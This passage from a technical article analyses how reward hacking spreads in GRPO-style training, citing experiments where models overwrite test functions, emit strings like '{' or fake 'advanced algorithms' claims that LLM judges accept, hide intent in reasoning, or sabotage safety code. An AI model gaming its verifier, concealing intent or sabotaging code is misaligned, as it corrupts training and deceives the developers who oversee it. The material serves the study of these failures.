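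| Fall in the share of failed honest attempts | GRPO, G = 8 | Dr. GRPO, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| from 1% to 0.1% | about 340 updates | about 1,030 updates |
| from 0.1% to 0.01% | about 3,400 updates | about 10,300 updates |

The number of updates depends on the learning rate, but under either method each further tenfold reduction in failures takes ten times as many updates as the one before. In this model, failures never disappear, but they become too rare to affect training.

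A simulation by Li and colleagues gives nearly the same ratio, 2.98, in a related case. They sampled groups of eight from a policy with two options that always earned the same reward and a third that never earned any. Here too, the policy moved only when a group contained a failure. The rewarded option that was more common at the start reached 90 percent after a median of 2,433 updates under GRPO and 7,258 under Dr. GRPO across 300 runs.

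Part of this threefold difference comes from GRPO's larger overall step size. Even in a group with four hacks and four failures, σ is 0.5 and σ² is 0.25, so GRPO takes twice as large a step. Doubling Dr. GRPO's learning rate to compensate would shrink the difference in a group with seven hacks from a factor of three to about 1.5. An optimizer such as Adam, which rescales the gradient, would also remove some of the difference in overall size. GRPO would still give nearly saturated prompts more weight relative to evenly split ones.

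### A reward for which normalization slowed the exploit

An experiment with models that read images seems to contradict this derivation. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO, RLOO and DAPO (another variant of GRPO) under a reward designed to be easy to exploit. Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones.

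The reward did not depend on whether a question was risky. It gave 5 points for the exact phrase "i'm sorry, i cannot assist with that request", 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. Responses over 15 words lost half a point for every five extra words. A model could therefore earn the maximum by answering every question with that exact phrase.

The 2-billion-parameter model reached high reward fastest under RLOO and slowest under GRPO. After training, a larger model acting as a judge labeled 48 to 53 percent of the GRPO models' outputs as hacks, depending on model size, compared with 67 to 68 percent for RLOO. The DAPO figures were 67.2 percent for the smallest model, 48.5 percent for the middle one and 45.5 percent for the largest. The judge did not count justified refusals of risky questions as hacks, so even a model that always gave the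 same refusal could score well below 100 percent.

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO's normalization dilutes extreme rewards. The arithmetic supports this for their reward. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges an advantage if the standard deviation is below 1 and shrinks it if it is above 1. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the division at least doubles every advantage in a mixed group. With rewards of 5 and −1, the gap between the rewards and the standard deviation are both six times as large. The table compares the advantage of one successful exploit in a group with seven other responses.

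| Rewards: exploit and others | Standard deviation | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.33 | 2.65 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 5 and −1 | 1.98 | 2.65 | 5.25 | 6 |

GRPO gives the exploit 2.65 in both cases, because an advantage in a group of eight can't exceed √7 however large the reward is. RLOO and Dr. GRPO pass the size of the reward on to the update. Compared with them, GRPO strengthens a rare exploit of an ordinary pass/fail verifier and weakens one that earns an outsized reward. (By the same rescaling, it can amplify small secondary rewards when the main reward is equal across the group.)

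The experiment doesn't establish that dilution caused the difference, though. The RLOO run also included the KL penalty in the reward, so the scaling of advantages wasn't its only difference from the GRPO run. The DAPO results are harder to reconcile with the explanation. The listed settings suggest that the DAPO runs kept GRPO's normalization, since they differed from GRPO only in the type of loss and the clip range. Yet the smallest DAPO model hacked about as much as the RLOO models, so normalization can't have been the only thing that mattered.

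Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO as the safest choice when a reward may be unreliable. Their results support that advice for rewards like the one they tested, but it shouldn't be extended to a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, because GRPO's normalization then enlarges the advantage of a rare hack instead of shrinking it.

### Where both methods end up

Dr. GRPO changes how quickly a policy approaches saturation, but the learning signal is still zero once every rollout exploits the loophole. In language-model runs with a known exploit, Li and colleagues found that both GRPO and Dr. GRPO usually ended in almost complete exploitation.

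The training reward was the average of two rewards, one for correctness and one that a model could collect without solving the task. In mathematics, the second reward went to any negative final answer, although only about 5 percent of the problems given to the Qwen models had a negative answer. In programming, it went to any program that finished within 3 milliseconds, which was too fast for a correct solution. Each run lasted 500 steps, with no KL penalty. The table shows how often the models produced the behavior that earned the second reward on held-out problems.

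| Model | Behavior | Before training | After GRPO | After Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | negative answer | 0.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | negative answer | 0.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | negative answer | 6.9% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | negative answer | 6.5% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | program exits at once | 64.1% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | program exits at once | 29.7% | 91.4% | 93.0% |

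In the mathematics runs, accuracy ended between 2 and 8 percent under both methods, compared with 31 to 77 percent for models trained on correctness alone. Most of the low-accuracy policies had not reached the maximum reward. A wrong negative answer and a correct positive one each earned half a point, so a group whose rollouts all earned half a point lost its signal with half the available reward uncollected.

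In a different setting, where the second reward went to short responses, the safer method differed between two models. With Llama-3.2-3B, the GRPO run ended up guessing answers in a few tokens without reasoning, while the Dr. GRPO run still reasoned in short responses and stayed much more accurate. With Llama-3.1-8B, the GRPO run kept reasoning, but the Dr. GRPO run fell to 27 percent accuracy, compared with 77 percent for training on correctness alone.

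## How exploits spread through training in recorded runs

The models that Li and colleagues trained ended up exploiting the loophole almost every time because a second reward directly reinforced this. In most other recorded runs, models had to exploit a flaw in the verifier itself, and the results varied much more. By the end, some models were hacking in almost every response and others in about 80 percent of responses, while some never started.

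### Seeding an exploit with a few examples

In the game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turns the game into a programming task with two files, one for the model's expression and one for the test. The model has to return both files, so it can also change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. A separate check against the original numbers, not used in the reward, shows whether the model solved the problem.

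Of eight models that went straight into GRPO training, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit this loophole on their own. The other six got better at the game.

The outcome changed when Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, and about 1.2 percent of these were hacks. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked when GRPO began, but those that learned the exploit did so within 100 steps. The hack rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training.

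In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked in 96.3 percent of its responses under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and in 85.0 percent when sampled at temperature 1, which follows the model's own probabilities. The lower figure is more relevant to GRPO because a group consists of sampled rollouts. A model that hacks almost every time under greedy decoding can still produce enough other responses when sampled to give some groups unequal rewards.

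Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B really solved a smaller share of problems as hacking spread, so the exploit replaced solutions they had been able to write. For the two models that hacked without the fine-tuning, that share leveled off instead.

The hack rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B after the same fine-tuning, and below 20 percent for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. But Llama-3.2-3B reached about 80 percent after fine-tuning on a smaller set of 2,000 examples, even when only 5 percent of them were hacks. That is 100 hacks, fewer than the roughly 190 in the larger set, so their proportion seems to matter more than their number.

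Exploits do not always spread quickly. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack exploitable coding problems very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. In Countdown-Code, the same edit to the test file works on every problem, so the model has much less to generalize.

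### Failed hacks, a retreat and a second attempt

An exploit can also fail at first and return later in a better form. Wu and Tang observed this in their two models that could overwrite the test function. They trained each for 200 steps with GRPO, using 16 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and a KL penalty weight of 0.001.

In roughly the first ten steps, many rollouts rewrote the test function, but most of these rollouts earned little reward because the new function contained assertions that the model's own code could not pass. Between about steps 10 and 25, the models mostly wrote honest solutions, but they rarely solved the medium and hard problems in the training set. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the function, this time with the print statements described earlier, and these hacks dominated the rest of training. Both models followed this sequence with all five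 random seeds.

Pass rates can explain much of this. A type of response gains probability on average when it passes more often than the policy's responses overall. The failed rewrites passed less often than that, so they declined, and honest attempts gained a little. The version with print statements passed almost every time, so it gained probability at the expense of both. Wu and Tang also suggest that the models learned what kind of output passes during the honest phase, but they did not test this separately.

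Wu and Tang tested whether a shortage of honest reward brings the hacking back. On a mix of easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving problems and never returned to hacking, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved fewer and did return to it. They then capped the number of correct rollouts that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256. Lower caps shortened the honest phase and led to successful hacks sooner in both models.

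The cap weakens the reinforcement of correct solutions without changing the reward for a hack, so this is good causal evidence that correct solutions and hacks compete. It doesn't show that easier problems make a model safe. Li and colleagues' proof implies that a perfectly reliable exploit eventually displaces honest attempts if they sometimes fail, and 200 steps may have been too few for this to happen in Phi-4-mini-instruct.

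On the medium and hard problems, Phi-4-mini-instruct ended up hacking in 99.9 percent of its responses and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in 78.9 percent. Two newer models that Wu and Tang trained the same way, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, reached 79.0 and 75.2 percent. The Phi-4-mini-instruct model that had learned to hack solved 1.2 percent of test problems when it could not overwrite the tests, compared with 15.2 percent for a copy trained without the loophole.

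### Predicting which exploit comes first

A verifier often has several flaws, and the one that most readily gets wrong answers accepted isn't always the one a policy exploits first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), using language models as verifiers. These verifiers compare the policy's answer with a reference answer and sometimes accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct.

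An exploit can only gain from training if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is how often the starting policy produces the pattern, and the false-positive rate is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. The result is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training.

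In one run with 256 responses per step, 2.13 percent of responses contained the claim that the policy's "advanced algorithms" had confirmed the answer. The judge accepted this claim on 61 percent of problems, so its exposure was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. A vaguer claim that the answer could be proved had a 90 percent acceptance rate but appeared in only 0.59 percent of responses, so its exposure was about 1.4. The "advanced algorithms" claim spread first.

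The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced such patterns naturally, with only 19 of 174,760 responses matching any of the 14 types studied. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning, with each pattern in 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples. They then ran GRPO for 300 steps with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty.

An exploit counted as having taken hold when its share of the test responses had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure before training came first in all 12. The false-positive rate alone predicted the right pattern in six of them, and propensity alone in two.

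Each exploit took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded responses, at a step roughly inversely proportional to its exposure. This is consistent with an exploit needing a few hundred rewards to become established, with the one that accumulates them fastest taking hold first. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs.

Lyu and colleagues also trained six models with only two added patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six, and its predicted range for the timing was also correct. However, these results all come from one small model and a list of known patterns, which can't include exploits that nobody has thought of.

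A model's initial tendency to exploit a loophole can also change before any exploit becomes common. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on a judge model's scores, adding half a point whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478.

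Hacking started earlier when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. In the instruction-following task, the odds of using the rewarded words were 1.09 times as high in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, and hacking began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and hacking began at step 478. This is probably because rewarding good responses made the rewarded words more common from the start but worked against self-praise.

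### Why the exploits took hold only on hard prompts

In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved in one or two of eight attempts, and not on easy problems, which it had solved in five to seven. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the set of problems. In seven of them, an exploit took hold on the hard set alone, and in the other five, no exploit took hold on either set.

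The judges accepted 14.7 percent of the pattern responses on both the hard and the easy problems, but the other responses in a group passed less often on the hard ones. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of all responses on hard problems and 61 to 67 percent on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and only 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one.

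Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, would not remove this difference. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without that division, the advantages would be 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

Whether an exploit spreads also depends on how often the judge rejects it compared with other answers. Suppose the judge accepts a pattern on half of all problems. Training makes the pattern more likely on the hard set, where the average acceptance rate is about 20 percent. On the easy set, the average is above 60 percent, so the pattern does worse than an ordinary answer and becomes rarer.

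The hard-prompt finding depends partly on how unreliable these exploits were. Overwriting a test function works almost every time, so it would have a small positive average advantage even on a problem that the model usually solves. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did return to hacking on Wu and Tang's easier problems. The hard and easy sets also came from different mixtures of sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

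### How one exploit replaces another

Exposure predicts the first exploit but not later ones. Early in a run, a new pattern is compared mainly with ordinary answers. Once an exploit fills most of each group, a new pattern must pass more often than that exploit to gain probability.

Take a group with seven responses of "{" and one of "Thought process:". One of the judges accepted "{" on 69 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 86 percent. If it accepts only "Thought process:" on a given problem, that response has a GRPO advantage of +2.65. If it accepts only "{", the advantage is −2.65. If it accepts or rejects both, every advantage is zero. Averaged over problems, "Thought process:" has an advantage of

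2.65 × (0.86 − 0.69) ≈ +0.45

so it gains on "{". A pattern that the judge accepted on only 30 percent of problems would have an average advantage of about −1.03 and would disappear. The same calculation applies to honest attempts, which can displace an exploit only if they succeed more often than the exploit passes. If the exploit always passes, nothing can have a positive average advantage against it.

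The policy also has to keep sampling the better pattern, since GRPO can't reinforce a response that never appears. The table shows the results of the six runs with two added patterns. Its percentages are false-positive rates measured before training.

| First exploit | Other pattern | First took hold | Other took hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "advanced algorithms" claim, 61% | claim of a proof, 90% | step 60 | never |
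| same patterns, second run | same | step 50 | step 70 |
| "{", 69% | "Thought process:", 86% | step 40 | step 50 |
| same patterns, second run | same | step 40 | step 170 |
| claim of a proof, 90% | fake system notice, 30% | step 60 | never |
| same patterns, second run | same | step 50 | never |

In the three runs where a second exploit took hold, it had replaced the first by step 300. In the first run in the table, claiming a proof would have been the better exploit, but the policy had stopped doing it, so the weaker exploit survived. Lyu and colleagues saw later exploits in three other runs, and in all six runs the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the first.

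Closing one loophole can shift exploitation to another. In four repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues made the reward reject one of the patterns, and another pattern took hold every time. In the two runs that blocked the pattern that had originally come first, the next exploit appeared only 10 and 20 steps later.

A group can lose its signal even if the exploit doesn't work on every problem. Both judges in the table used greedy decoding, so each should give the same verdict on identical answers to the same problem. If all eight rollouts are "{", all eight pass on about 69 percent of problems and fail on the rest. Either way, the rewards within each group are equal, so the update is zero.

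### Larger runs and partly exploitable task sets

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, often trained for only a few hundred steps. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used more compute in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, though their model was no larger. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO for about 500 steps on 64 H100 processors, using the standard reinforcement learning setup for the Olmo 3 models.

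The task was the kind of rule inference described earlier. The model had to explain why some trains go east and others west, for example because the eastbound ones carry a red car. However, an answer that just listed the eastbound trains also passed. To measure the hacking, Helff and colleagues retested each answer after renaming the trains and cars, since a real rule still works under new names and a list doesn't.

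The training reward and the score after renaming rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the training reward was about 3.5 points higher, out of a maximum of 10. If every accepted answer earned the full 10 points, about 35 percent of responses were hacks. The gap was still growing when the run ended. In a second run, which used the renamed test as the reward, the gap stayed near zero.

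Released models use the same exploit at very different rates. On 1,000 of these tasks, Olmo-3 32B never used it, while Olmo-3.1 32B, which had more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times. GPT-5 used it four times and GPT-5 nano 368 times. Across all the models, 458 cases came from tasks in the upper half of the difficulty scale and 40 from the lower half. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models for such tasks, so these counts don't show how the behavior developed.

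Baker and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe exploits in the training of larger models. Khalifa and colleagues summarize both reports. In the first, o3-mini learned to rewrite grading scripts and override verification functions, and under stronger optimization it hid this intent in its reasoning but kept hacking at high rates. In the second, Claude models that had learned to hack coding tests went on to sabotage safety-related code in unrelated settings. These findings show that the problem isn't confined to small models, but a high hack rate alone doesn't show that the rate had stopped rising or that every rollout in a group was hacking.

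In realistic task sets, a model may also be able to exploit only some of the prompts. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found wrong patches that pass the tests for 28.5 percent of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and for 5 of 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a training environment. Though the samples are small, they suggest that weak tests are common but not universal.

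The hack rate for a whole training set can hide complete saturation on part of it. If weak tests were a model's only loophole, its overall hack rate could not rise much above the share of tasks that have them. If a quarter of tasks had weak tests, a hack rate of 25 percent could mean that every rollout on those tasks was a hack, while the other tasks still provided a useful signal. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained models on a mix of math problems with and without a loophole, and the models learned to hack where the loophole existed.

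### How many groups were probably unanimous

No run in this section with known exploits has a published count of equal-reward groups. Wu and Tang tracked the share of each type of rollout at every step, as did *Steering RL Training*. Khalifa and colleagues tracked hack rates and the share of problems really solved. Helff and colleagues compared average scores, and so did Wang, Hao and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues kept only the responses their detectors flagged, so they had to estimate advantages from average acceptance rates.

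If the average hack rate is h and rollouts are independent, the share of groups that consist entirely of hacks is at least h^G, by the same inequality as before. The table applies this bound to three GRPO experiments. A dash means the main description of the run gives no KL weight.

| Run | KL weight | G | Onset | Final hack rate | All-hack groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 8 | within 100 steps | 85.0%, sampled | at least 27% |
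| Wu and Tang: Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.001 | 16 | about step 25 | 99.9% | at least 98% |
| Wu and Tang: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.001 | 16 | about step 25 | 78.9% | at least 2% |
| *Steering RL Training*: Qwen3-4B | – | 16 | steps 80–100 | 79% | at least 2% |

The onsets aren't strictly comparable, because *Steering RL Training* dates onset to when hacks outnumber correct rollouts, while Wu and Tang date it to the start of the phase in which successful hacks return. All the final rates come from evaluations after training, so the last column is an estimate of the groups the trained model would produce rather than a count of actual groups.

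Only Phi-4-mini-instruct was clearly close to full exploit saturation. A hack rate near 79 percent leaves the share of all-hack groups very uncertain. If the model hacked at the same rate on every prompt, only about 2 percent of groups of 16 would be all hacks. If it always hacked on 79 percent of the prompts and never on the others, the share would be 79 percent. In the first case, there would still be plenty of reward differences to learn from if the other responses failed, but in the second there would be none on most prompts.

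A group that mixes hacks with correct solutions can also have equal rewards. *Steering RL Training* used groups of 16, and the acceptance rate of at least 0.93 estimated earlier implies that at least 31 percent of those groups would have had equal rewards, even if few of them contained only hacks.

Logging the Advantage Collapse Rate would have shown whether these runs lost their learning signal. *PAPO* (2026) tracked a similar measure, the share of responses with zero advantage, for Qwen2.5-7B in an ordinary run that rewarded correct answers. That share rose from about 40 to 69 percent as accuracy leveled off. Response length and KL divergence are more common measurements, but they are poor substitutes. Wang, Joshi and colleagues found that both changed in similar ways in a hacking model and in one trained without the loophole.

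## How the balance between hacks and correct answers shifts and then stalls

A verifier that accepts both a hack and a correct answer gives them the same reward, so the reward doesn't favor either. Their ratio still changes during training because each update also depends on how often the policy already produces each kind of response, and on how making one response more likely affects the probability of others. The change slows as the acceptance rate p approaches 1, and it stops once all the responses within each group get the same reward.

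### An equation for the ratio

Moya and colleagues track the ratio of hacks to correct answers by its logarithm, z = log(q / (1 − q)), where q is the share of accepted responses that are hacks. If q is 60 percent, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 and z is about 0.41. When z rises, hacks are becoming more common relative to correct answers.

Write s_H for the average of ∇log π over hacks, s_C for the same average over correct answers and s_R for the average over rejected responses. Each is the direction in which the weights must move to make that kind of response more likely. The gradient of the acceptance rate is then

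∇p = p(1 − p) [(1 − q) s_C + q s_H − s_R]

The Dr. GRPO update described earlier has the same form, with σ² in place of p(1 − p). A small step along ∇p changes z in proportion to (s_H − s_C) · ∇p, where the dot product is positive if the two directions broadly agree. Substituting the first formula gives

rate of change of z = p(1 − p) [(s_H − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q ‖s_H − s_C‖²]

The factor p(1 − p), familiar from the earlier toy policy, sets the speed but can't change the direction.

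Moya and colleagues call the last term in the brackets the hack bias. Hacks contribute to the gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so this term is never negative, and it grows with q if the averages stay the same. The other term is the leakage from learning correct answers. It is positive if the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. It can also be negative, in which case it counteracts the hack bias.

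Both terms were computed exactly in a small simulated policy that chose among 48 fixed responses to each of eight prompts. At the start, the leakage was −1 and the hack bias was 4q, so hacks gained on correct answers only if q was above 25 percent. When q started at 50 percent, correct answers became rarer throughout the run. They rose and then fell when q started at 30 percent, and kept rising when it started at 10 percent. Changing only the rejected responses also altered the outcome when q started at 30 percent. Correct answers declined after a brief rise with a leakage of +1, and increased throughout with a leakage of −3.

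The equation describes infinitely small steps along the exact gradient, with a fixed verifier and no division by the standard deviation. The averages s_H, s_C and s_R change as the policy changes, so a hacked share that is growing now may not keep growing.

### Three outcomes with separate scores

The simplest case is a softmax policy with one hack, one correct answer and one rejected response, each with its own adjustable score. Here the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q, and the equation reduces to

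rate of change of z = (1 − p) × (probability of the hack − probability of the correct answer)

The more common of the two accepted responses therefore gains on the other. If the policy hacks 30 percent of the time and answers correctly 20 percent of the time, the rate of gain is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. If p, the total probability of an accepted response, is 0.99 with the same three-to-two split, the rate is 0.01 × 0.198, or about 0.002.

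The table shows how this policy changes as training continues. The figures come from the equation, not from measurements, and the last column assumes exact gradients and a learning rate of 1.

| Rejected | Hack | Correct | Hacked share q | Updates since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 60% | – |
| 10% | 62% | 28% | 69% | about 9 |
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 83% | about 57 |
| 0.1% | 93% | 7% | 93% | about 500 |

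At first, correct answers and hacks both become more common, because both are accepted and replace rejected responses. Once few rejected responses remain, hacks start to replace correct answers. From then on, reward rises while correctness falls, which meets the formal definition of reward hacking given earlier.

In this model, the shift never reverses, but it slows as rejected responses become rarer. If correct answers had started at 30 percent and the hack at 20, correct answers would have ended ahead by the same margin.

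*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) derives the same tendency for two correct solutions to one problem. The derivation was meant to explain why RLVR makes models' solutions less varied, but it requires only that both responses earn the same reward, so it also applies to a hack and a correct answer. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for a policy that mixes several fixed behaviors. Among the behaviors with the highest average reward, the ratio of a more common one to a less common one keeps increasing as long as some other behavior earns less.

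GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of the shift. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a factor of √(p(1 − p)) in place of p(1 − p). At p = 0.99, that is about 0.1 instead of 0.01. But the formula uses the standard deviation over all possible responses. With groups of eight, GRPO's average update near saturation is proportional to 1 − p, as calculated earlier, so the shift still stalls.

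An exact tie doesn't last either. When Lochab and colleagues started a toy policy with equal probabilities for all outputs, GRPO amplified whichever correct output happened to be sampled more often, until the policy collapsed onto it. Rad and colleagues compare this randomness to genetic drift. In GRPO, the drift also stops at saturation, because groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward produce no update.

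A related experiment in *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) suggests that an established lead is hard to overturn. The experiment rewarded the most common answer in each group. On 1,792 questions, one answer reached a probability of 95 percent, and no other answer overtook it during further training. The comparison is loose because that reward directly favors the leading answer, while a pass/fail verifier doesn't.

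### How similar responses move together

The three-outcome model predicts that correct answers win if they start in the majority. Li and colleagues prove that a fully reliable exploit eventually beats less reliable honest attempts, even if it starts out rare. The leakage term reconciles these seemingly contradictory results.

In the three-outcome model, making rejected responses rarer has no particular effect on correct answers. Suppose instead that the policy can only choose between hacking and making an honest attempt, and that half of the honest attempts fail. The policy then can't make failures rarer without also making correct answers rarer. This makes s_C and s_R equal, so the leakage is zero and only the hack bias is left. The table compares these cases with one in which hacks and correct answers come from the same kind of attempt.

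| What the policy can adjust separately | Leakage | Hack bias | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| hacks, correct answers and rejected responses | −1 | 2q | grows if above 50% |
| hacks and honest attempts, some of which fail | 0 | 2q | always grows |
| attempts that may end as hacks or correct answers, and responses that always fail | 0 | 0 | stays the same |

The last row may describe programs that pass weak tests by accident. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One set of runs took its reward from the benchmark's original tests (about three per task), and the other from a much larger collection, which Zhang also used to score the trained models and to flag programs that only the original tests accepted. Over 400 steps of GRPO, with groups of eight and no KL penalty, the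 rate of flagged programs in the runs rewarded by the original tests stayed flat in two models and fell in the third.

Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that the larger test set rejected in the main model's runs, and found that about 48 percent were actually wrong. The original tests were rewarding real errors, but training didn't make those errors more common. These programs looked like honest attempts, so their gradients probably resembled those of correct programs, which would make both terms in the equation small. Zhang did not measure the gradients, and the result may not hold for larger models or longer runs. Still, it is good evidence that the hacked share doesn't automatically rise when a verifier has gaps.

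A verifier's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of these cases applies. Rad and colleagues summarize accuracy with Youden's index, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their model, which gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance, a positive index is enough for training to eliminate wrong answers. But a verifier could reject 99 percent of wrong answers and still accept one particular hack every time. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested such systematic errors on a simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, learning was slower, leveled off early or collapsed, and Youden's index predicted the outcome poorly.

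### The digit-replacement experiment

Moya and colleagues also tested their predictions in a language model, Qwen2-0.5B. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing every digit with a pair of digits. If the rule turns 1 into 21 and 2 into 12, for example, the input 112212 becomes 212112122112. A response was correct only if all 12 digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. The prompt also contained a hint with the right last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack.

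They fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong last digit. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with two prompts per round, eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. Unlike the version analyzed in the theory, this GRPO divided by the standard deviation and used sampled gradients with an Adam-type optimizer. The table gives averages over five seeds on test prompts.

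| Fine-tuning examples: correct / hack / rejected | Acceptance rate | Correct responses | Hacked share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 69.5% → 99.4% | 30.5% → 2.2% | 56.2% → 97.8% |
| 40% / 40% / 20% | 80.5% → 98.8% | 31.2% → 0.5% | 61.2% → 99.5% |

With the first mixture, all five seeds showed the same three changes. Hacks outnumbered correct answers from the start, so the three-outcome model predicts the right direction, but it greatly underestimates the size of the shift. Starting from the same probabilities, it gives a hacked share of only about 72 percent when acceptance reaches 99.4 percent.

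The model in which failures and correct answers come from the same honest attempts fits the measurements much better. At the start, about half of the responses that weren't hacks were correct. If that proportion had stayed the same, a failure rate of 0.6 percent would have meant 0.6 percent correct answers and a hacked share of 98.8 percent, which is close to the measured 97.8 percent. The rejected examples used in fine-tuning differed from correct answers only in the last digit, so training against them probably suppressed correct answers too.

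The experiment ended at about the point where the stall begins, so it doesn't show whether the last 2 percent of correct answers would survive. At an acceptance rate of 99.4 percent, all eight answers would be accepted in at least 95 percent of groups. The trainer skipped the update when neither group in a round had mixed results, so if the training prompts behaved like the test prompts, more than 90 percent of further rounds would have left the weights unchanged.

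### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that training logs alone don't guarantee that a developer can notice the shift and correct it, even if the logs contain every prompt, rollout, reward, probability and gradient.

A prompt might ask for the best result among a day's trades, and every test might include at least one profitable trade. Program A starts its running maximum at zero, and program B starts it at the first trade's result. Both pass every test and differ only on days when every trade loses money, when A returns zero and B returns the smallest loss. Which is correct depends on what the designer wanted for those days.

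| What the designer wanted on losing days | Program A | Program B | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| either result is fine | correct | correct | none |
| zero | correct | hack | make B rarer without making A rarer |
| the smallest loss | hack | correct | make A rarer without making B rarer |

The verifier gives the same rewards in all three cases, so training from the same starting point with the same random choices produces the same record. An alarm based on that record can't detect whether there are hacks, because it goes off as often when both programs are correct as when one is a hack.

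Knowing that one program is a hack doesn't identify which one. A method that uses only the record must give A the same label whether the designer wanted zero or the smallest loss, so the label is wrong in one case. A method that guesses at random still errs with probability at least one half in one of the cases.

The record also can't guarantee what Moya and colleagues call selective control, which means making hacks rarer without making correct answers rarer. An update that achieves selective control if the designer wanted zero has the opposite effect if the designer wanted the smallest loss.

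They illustrated this in the simulated policy by adding a penalty on the size of the reward gradient. The strongest penalty gave selective control at fewer than a quarter of the recorded times, and the weaker ones never did. When they swapped the labels of the correct and hacked groups, training without a penalty gave selective control at every recorded time. The penalty changed which group became rarer, but the method did not use correctness to determine which group that would be. A KL penalty with a fixed reference model has the same limitation because it restricts how far the policy moves without using information about which accepted answers are correct.

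These results concern worst-case guarantees and don't mean that every monitor fails. Someone who reads a rollout that overwrites the test function can tell that it is a hack, because they have information about the task that the verifier lacks. That information rules out some possible meanings of "correct", which more rewards from the same verifier never do. Moya and colleagues use such outside checks in projected audit correction, described in a later section.

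### Does the stall limit the damage or preserve it?

Once a prompt stalls, the reward stops reinforcing the hack. In the three-outcome example, 17 percent of responses are still correct when 1 percent are rejected, and 7 percent are still correct when 0.1 percent are rejected. If the remaining failures suddenly disappeared at either point, for instance because updates on other prompts removed them, the reward would stop displacing those correct answers. In that limited sense, it is better for a prompt to saturate early than to keep producing a few failures for thousands of updates.

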